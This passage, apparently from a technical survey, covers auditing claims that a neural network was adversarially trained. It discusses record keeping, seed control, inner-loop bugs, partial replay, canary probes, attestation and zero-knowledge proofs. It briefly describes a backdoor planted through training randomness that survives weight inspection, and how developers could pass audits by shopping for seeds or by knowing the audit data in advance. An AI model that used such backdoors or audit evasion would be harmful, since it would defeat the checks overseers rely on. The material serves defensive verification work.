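To check a procedure claim, an auditor has to establish that the developer ran the stated algorithm with the stated settings, and that this run produced the deployed network. Reading the code settles neither point, because a developer can show one program and run another. An audit of the whole run can proceed in this order:

1. Collect the training code, the settings, the random seeds, a record of the training data and the saved checkpoints.
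2. Read the inner loop, the part of the code that alters the training inputs, and measure the changes it makes.
3. Repeat part of the run and compare the results with the checkpoints.
4. Confirm that the last checkpoint is the deployed network.
5. Test that network on data the developer has never seen.

### What the record has to contain

Developers often identify code and data by a version number or a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. But as *Paper-Faithful Federated Learning* (2026) points out, the source code's version number doesn't identify files that someone edited afterwards, and a hash of the list of data files doesn't cover their contents, so the auditor should ask for hashes of the code and data files themselves.

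Besides the weights, a complete checkpoint in *ReplayAudit* (2026) includes the optimiser's running averages and step counts, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generators and the current position in the data. The random state matters even more in adversarial training, because it determines where each search starts. The order of the data can also be a problem, since it may depend on how many machines the run used. *OPEN-1B* (2026) avoids this by computing the order only from the seed and the data lists, so an auditor with one device can repeat a step that a cluster carried out.

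If the developer picks the seed, a run can be genuine but unrepresentative. The seed alone can halve robust accuracy, as it did in Li and colleagues' TRADES runs, so a developer could train several times and submit the run with the best figures. A dishonest developer could also tamper with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor planted this way that withstands inspection of the weights, even though the trainer otherwise follows the training algorithm faithfully.

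The auditor can prevent this by supplying the seed once the developer has committed to the code and data by handing over their hashes. The seed then fixes the initial weights, the order of the data and the random starts. The auditor should issue only one seed, or count how many the developer requests. If training is already over, the auditor can repeat it with a new seed, but this tests the procedure and doesn't check the randomness used to train the deployed network.

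### Faults in the inner loop

An auditor can find many faults by running the inner loop on a single batch and recording the largest change to any pixel and the loss before and after.

| Fault | What the code or a trial batch shows | What tests of the finished network show |
|---|---|---|
| The code applies ε to rescaled pixels | The largest change, converted back to pixels, isn't ε | Robust accuracy drops well below the stated budget |
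| Pixels run from 0 to 255, but ε assumes 0 to 1 | The loss hardly rises | About as fragile as an ordinary network |
| The search doesn't clip changes to the budget | Some changes exceed ε | Clean accuracy may be unusually low |
| The search has the wrong sign | The loss falls during the search | About as fragile as an ordinary network |
| The weight update uses the original inputs | The altered inputs never enter the loss | About as fragile as an ordinary network |
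| A gradual increase in ε stops too early | The logged value of ε ends below the stated one | Robust accuracy drops well below the stated budget |
| The developer chose the final version on test images | The selection code reads the test set | Accuracy is lower on fresh images |

Several faults have the same effect on the finished network, so tests can reveal that something went wrong without revealing what.

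### A budget in the wrong units

Suppose a developer claims to have trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The code first scales the pixels to run from 0 to 1, then subtracts the mean and divides by a standard deviation of 0.25, a common way to prepare images for a network. It applies the budget after that division. A change of 8/255 at this point corresponds to a change in the image of

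0.25 × 8/255 = 2/255,

so the network has trained against an attacker a quarter as strong as the one in the claim. In practice each colour channel usually has its own standard deviation, so the true budget would also differ slightly between red, green and blue.

The training log would look normal. The step size shrinks by the same factor as the budget, so the search still has enough steps to cross the allowed range. The loss rises during each search, and many changes reach the limit of 8/255 that the code enforces.

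The developer's own test would probably use the same preprocessing code and so repeat the mistake. It might report a clean accuracy of 88% and a robust accuracy of 73% "at 8/255". De Palma's attack-trained network had almost exactly these figures at 2/255. At a true 8/255, they would nearly equal the RobustBench record, which alone should make an auditor suspicious.

The auditor then attacks the network from the outside, limiting the size of the changes in pixel values. In this invented case, robust accuracy is 73% at 2/255, 53% at 4/255 and 18% at 8/255, which refutes the developer's claim of 73% at 8/255. These tests require only the weights and the preprocessing. The network reaches the claimed accuracy at exactly a quarter of the stated budget, which hints at the cause of the discrepancy.

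But an auditor can't confirm that explanation from the weights. A developer who deliberately trained at 2/255 to preserve clean accuracy, then misreported the budget, could end up with the same network. Only the code shows that the search ran on rescaled pixels. The difference matters when the auditor has to decide whether the developer made a mistake or lied, and whether other models trained with the same code have the same fault.

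To correct the code, the developer can divide the budget and the step size by 0.25 as well, which gives a budget of 32/255 in the network's units. The developer can also make the division the network's first layer, so that the search works directly on pixels. In the audit described below, Jung and Szyller likewise computed the scores for selecting their test cases on unnormalised pixels.

### Repeating part of the run

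Repeating all of a large training run is usually too expensive, so several recent methods repeat a random sample of it. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer divides the run into segments of a fixed number of updates and publishes a combined hash of the checkpoints after each pass over the data. A random draw then selects the segments to check, using randomness generated after the hash was published. The verifier restores each selected segment's first checkpoint, repeats the updates and measures how far the result lies from the trainer's next checkpoint, relative to how far the weights moved. *OVIG* (2026) also requires each segment to start from the checkpoint at which the previous one ended, so that the trainer can't submit genuine segments from unrelated runs.

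If the developer falsified 10% of the segments, a random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one falsified segment. If the developer falsified only the last of 200 segments, the chance is 10%. The auditor should always check the last segment as well as the random ones, because a short burst of ordinary training at the end might undo some of the robustness.

The time saved depends on how many segments the auditor checks and on fixed steps such as loading the model. *ReplayAudit* tested this kind of check on the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter language model. The training took 363 seconds, and a check that repeated 34 updates took about 145 seconds.

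Results from different graphics cards rarely match exactly, because the cards may add numbers in a different order and so round them differently. *SciCheck* allows for small differences, but PGD could magnify them. Each step follows the sign of the gradient, so if a gradient entry is 0.0000001 on one card and −0.0000001 on another, the corresponding input value moves a full step in opposite directions on the two cards. An auditor of adversarial training may therefore need a larger tolerance, or hardware and software that reproduce the run exactly.

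*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to control these differences. The trainer works at higher precision and stores rounding decisions for the auditor, which slows training and takes up storage. All parties also have to trust the auditor, and a developer of a closed model would have to share its weights.

A successful repetition shows that the developer ran the code, including any bugs in it. In the scaling case, every segment would match because the auditor would repeat the same mistake, so the auditor has to read and measure the inner loop first.

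To check that the deployed network came from the training run, the auditor can compare a hash of the last checkpoint with a hash of the deployed file. If the developer compressed or converted the network after training, the hashes will differ. The auditor then has to repeat that step and should run the final tests on the resulting network, because small changes to the weights can change its robustness.

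### Relabelled training images as probes

An auditor who can repeat the training can also change the training data on purpose. Jung and Szyller used this in November 2026 to look for weaknesses that ordinary attacks miss. They gave some training images a false label, trained the network again and tested how easily an attack could bring back the true one. They call the relabelled images canaries, a term from privacy auditing. On CIFAR-10, the audit works as follows:

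1. Train a reference network on the original data. For each training image it classifies correctly, find the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest score.
2. Compute the margin m between the true class and the runner-up, and estimate how low an attacker could push it with m − ε‖∇m‖₁. As in the single-step attack, this treats the network as linear.
3. Take the 500 images with the lowest estimates, which make up 1% of the training set, and replace each label with the runner-up. Leave the images unchanged and keep no copies with the true label.
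4. Train a new network on this data with the defence under audit.
5. Keep the canaries to which the new network gives the false label. For each one, run a 20-step PGD search towards the true label. If the network returns the true label for a change within the budget, the canary counts as recovered.

The table compares recovery with an ordinary attack on test images that the same network classifies correctly. The budget was 8/255, except for randomised smoothing, where the search for the true label had an ℓ2 budget of 0.25.

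| Defence | Ordinary attack succeeds | Canaries given the false label | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |
| Randomised smoothing | 8.3% | 46.8% | 26.9% |
| CROWN-IBP | 15.3% | 32.8% | 31.7% |

With PGD training, the network learned the false label for 337 of the 500 canaries, and the search recovered 307 of them. A budget of 4/255 was already enough to recover 61% of the learned canaries. Over three runs with different training seeds, recovery ranged from 88.5% to 91.1%. Jung and Szyller also moved the canaries closer to the decision boundary and trained again. After two rounds, recovery for TRADES rose from 64.3% to 73.8%.

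No recovery occurred inside a certified radius for either of the two certified defences. One such recovery would have disproved a certificate, so the audit also checked the certification software. The certificates were much weaker for canaries than for ordinary images. The average radius was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images with smoothing, and 2.3/255 and about 11.7/255 with CROWN-IBP. About 4.6% of the CROWN-IBP canaries had a radius of zero.

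### Do canaries say anything about ordinary images?

The 36.8% and 91.1% figures measure different things, so the gap between them is not necessarily alarming. The ordinary attack turns right answers on test images into wrong ones, while the canary search turns wrong answers on training images into right ones, starting from images chosen because they lie close to a boundary. A good classifier might well do badly against the canary search. If it has memorised one cat image as a dog but learned that similar images show cats, a small change to that image should be enough to make it answer "cat".

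One of the experiments supports this reading. When the training data contained each canary once, the network learned 25% of the false labels, and the search recovered 66% of those. With ten copies of each, it learned 60% and the search recovered only 36%. If a high recovery rate meant a weak defence, repeating false labels would appear to strengthen the defence. The ranking of the defences is also odd, because TRADES had a much lower recovery rate than PGD training but also slightly lower robust accuracy on test images.

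Jung and Szyller checked whether the false labels had created the weakness. They paired each canary with a correctly labelled training image of the same class and a similar estimated margin. The PGD-trained network still gave the runner-up class for 23.8% of these ordinary images. The search recovered 99.2% of those, with an average change of 2.8/255, compared with 3.9/255 for the canaries. So the boundary also runs close to some ordinary images, and relabelling mainly makes this easier to observe. But the network already misclassifies those images, so an attacker has nothing to gain from them. A more direct test would be to attack the paired images that the network classifies correctly.

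The comparison with privacy auditing is also limited because adversarial training has no guarantee comparable to differential privacy. Privacy audits test differential privacy, which must hold for every possible training set, so a canary that reveals too much disproves the guarantee. In adversarial training, a recovery rate of 91.1% is compatible with a robust accuracy of 51%, and Jung and Szyller say that their audit's results don't describe an average sample. Their audit is better suited to finding unusually weak spots and testing certificates than to estimating how often an attacker would succeed.

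Auditing with canaries also examines a different network from the deployed one. Adding the canaries lowered the clean accuracy of the PGD-trained network from 84.2% to 81.2%. Every audit requires at least one new training run, so an auditor who has only the weights can't do one. A PGD training run took about 82 minutes on a current high-end chip, and the reference network requires another run.

### Attestation by the processor

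Developers who won't show an auditor their code, data or weights can still offer evidence about the run. The kind that needs the least computation relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the computer's owner can't read or alter. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses one to train a network and produce a signed statement about the training. The processor hashes the program when loading it. The program then hashes the data and settings, trains the network and hashes the resulting weights. Finally, the processor signs the hashes with a key that its manufacturer vouches for, and anyone can check the signature.

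Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the training time. That figure excludes the slowdown from working inside the sealed area, because the baseline training also ran there. The tests used an ordinary processor instead of a graphics card, and training a medium-sized network for ten passes over about 12,000 small photographs of faces took more than five hours. Seven-step PGD would take about eight times as long, or roughly 41 hours, but the hashing and signing would take no longer. Duddu and colleagues plan to support newer graphics cards that have their own sealed areas.

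The same system can attest to an attack-tested claim. The program creates adversarial examples from a test set at a given ε, measures the network's accuracy on them and has the processor sign the result. The auditor then doesn't need to see the weights to trust that the figure was computed correctly, but still has to examine the attack, because a weak one can make the network look more robust than it is.

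Duddu and colleagues state that an attestation guarantees that a computation took place, but not that it was correct. For example, it can show that someone trained a model with a differential privacy method, but not that the implementation provides the promised privacy. In the scaling case, the processor would sign a true statement that the faulty program produced these weights. An auditor can find the fault by matching the hash to published code and reading that code, but not from the signature alone.

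*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction in general terms, between whether a program reflects what its user wants and whether the computer ran it as claimed. Attestation can establish only the second, and only for people who trust the processor's manufacturer. An attacker who extracts a processor's signing key can forge its attestations.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

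A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, and it relies on mathematics rather than trusted hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment to the training data and the initial weights. Like a hash, the commitment prevents the developer from changing them later without detection, but unlike a hash, it reveals nothing about them. The developer then proves that each update followed from the previous weights, the committed data and the stated algorithm. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists what such a proof can rule out, including swapped training examples, skipped or reordered updates and altered settings.

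Producing a proof of training takes far more computation than checking one. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports that it took 22 minutes to prove a single update of VGG-11, an image network with 10 million weights, on a batch of 16 images. Verification took about a tenth of a second, however many updates the proof covered. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15 minutes per update for the same system. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) estimates that proving every step of 150 passes over the training data would take 118,671 hours, or about 13.5 years.

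These figures are for ordinary training. A proof of PGD training also has to cover the k search steps in each update, which multiplies the work by about k + 1. For k = 7, the estimate of 118,671 hours grows to about 950,000 hours, or 108 years. This estimate is rough because the search steps don't need gradients for the weights, which saves some work, but the proof also has to cover the sign and clipping operations, which adds some.

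IBP training would add much less, because it took only 2.3 times as long as ordinary training on Gowal and colleagues' small MNIST network. Even at that ratio, a proof for VGG-11 would take about three decades.

Proving the fine-tuning of a language model is closer to practical. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews a system for low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small addition to it. Proving one step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Adversarial training with ten search steps on the embeddings would raise this to roughly 20 to 45 minutes per update.

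A developer could reduce the computation by leaving the search out of the proof and showing only that each altered input stayed within the budget and had a higher loss than the original. That would take about two passes per update instead of eight, but it would allow the developer to use a much weaker search than PGD.

A proof can also miss a mistake made before the first step it covers. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, found that existing methods didn't fully verify the stage that turns raw data into training data. This stage includes normalisation, which caused the budget error in the scaling case. If the proof begins with normalised images and a budget of 8/255, every step in it can be correct while the budget in pixel units is still 2/255.

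### Proofs about the finished network

If a proof covers only the trained network, the computation it requires does not depend on the length of the training run. Tan and colleagues prove how much a network's training loss changes under a series of small changes to its weights, which tends to predict how well the network does on new data. This took 89 minutes for VGG-11, compared with 13.5 years to prove all the training steps. The link to performance on new data is mostly empirical, and the proof does not directly measure robustness to evasion attacks.

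In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the developer commits to the weights of a language model, the auditor then picks test texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters and texts of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds and checking the proof took less than half a second. The auditor can also ask for the loss on refusals of harmful requests. But the auditor cannot run gradient attacks, because the weights are hidden. The developer could run the attacks and prove the results, but has little reason to search hard for failures.

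In this protocol, the developer must commit to the weights before the auditor draws a new sample of audit data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) shows that if the developer knows the audit data before fixing the model, the model can pass a cryptographically sound audit and still lack the certified property on new data. The paper's remedy is to use audit data that are independent of both the model and its training data, which rules out public benchmarks and any test set that the developer has largely learned in an earlier audit. The paper proves that, with such data, a model that passes also has the property on the source of the data, up to a small error that the auditor can calculate.

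Luck and colleagues surveyed nine schemes for certifying a model without revealing it, none of which certifies adversarial robustness. Four certify accuracy, three certify fairness between groups, one certifies fairness to individuals, and one certifies differential privacy.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum et al., 2026) presents a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs of the bounds CROWN computes for a given input. CROWN encloses each activation function between straight lines. To save computation, the developer chooses these lines outside the proof and proves only that they are valid. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, a proof took five minutes to produce and ten seconds to check. The developer can use such a proof to support a claim of certified robustness without disclosing the weights. The system has the same limits as CROWN, so it can't prove robustness for inputs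 that need branch and bound.

In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) have the developer and the auditor compute the bounds jointly, so the auditor's test inputs also stay secret. This took 0.1 to 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection. The security proof assumes that both sides follow the protocol, so the method is a poor fit for an auditor who suspects the developer of cheating. Zero-knowledge proofs don't need that assumption, but they take longer. At five minutes each, proofs for 3,400 certified images would take about 12 days, and those for a random sample of 300 would take 25 hours.
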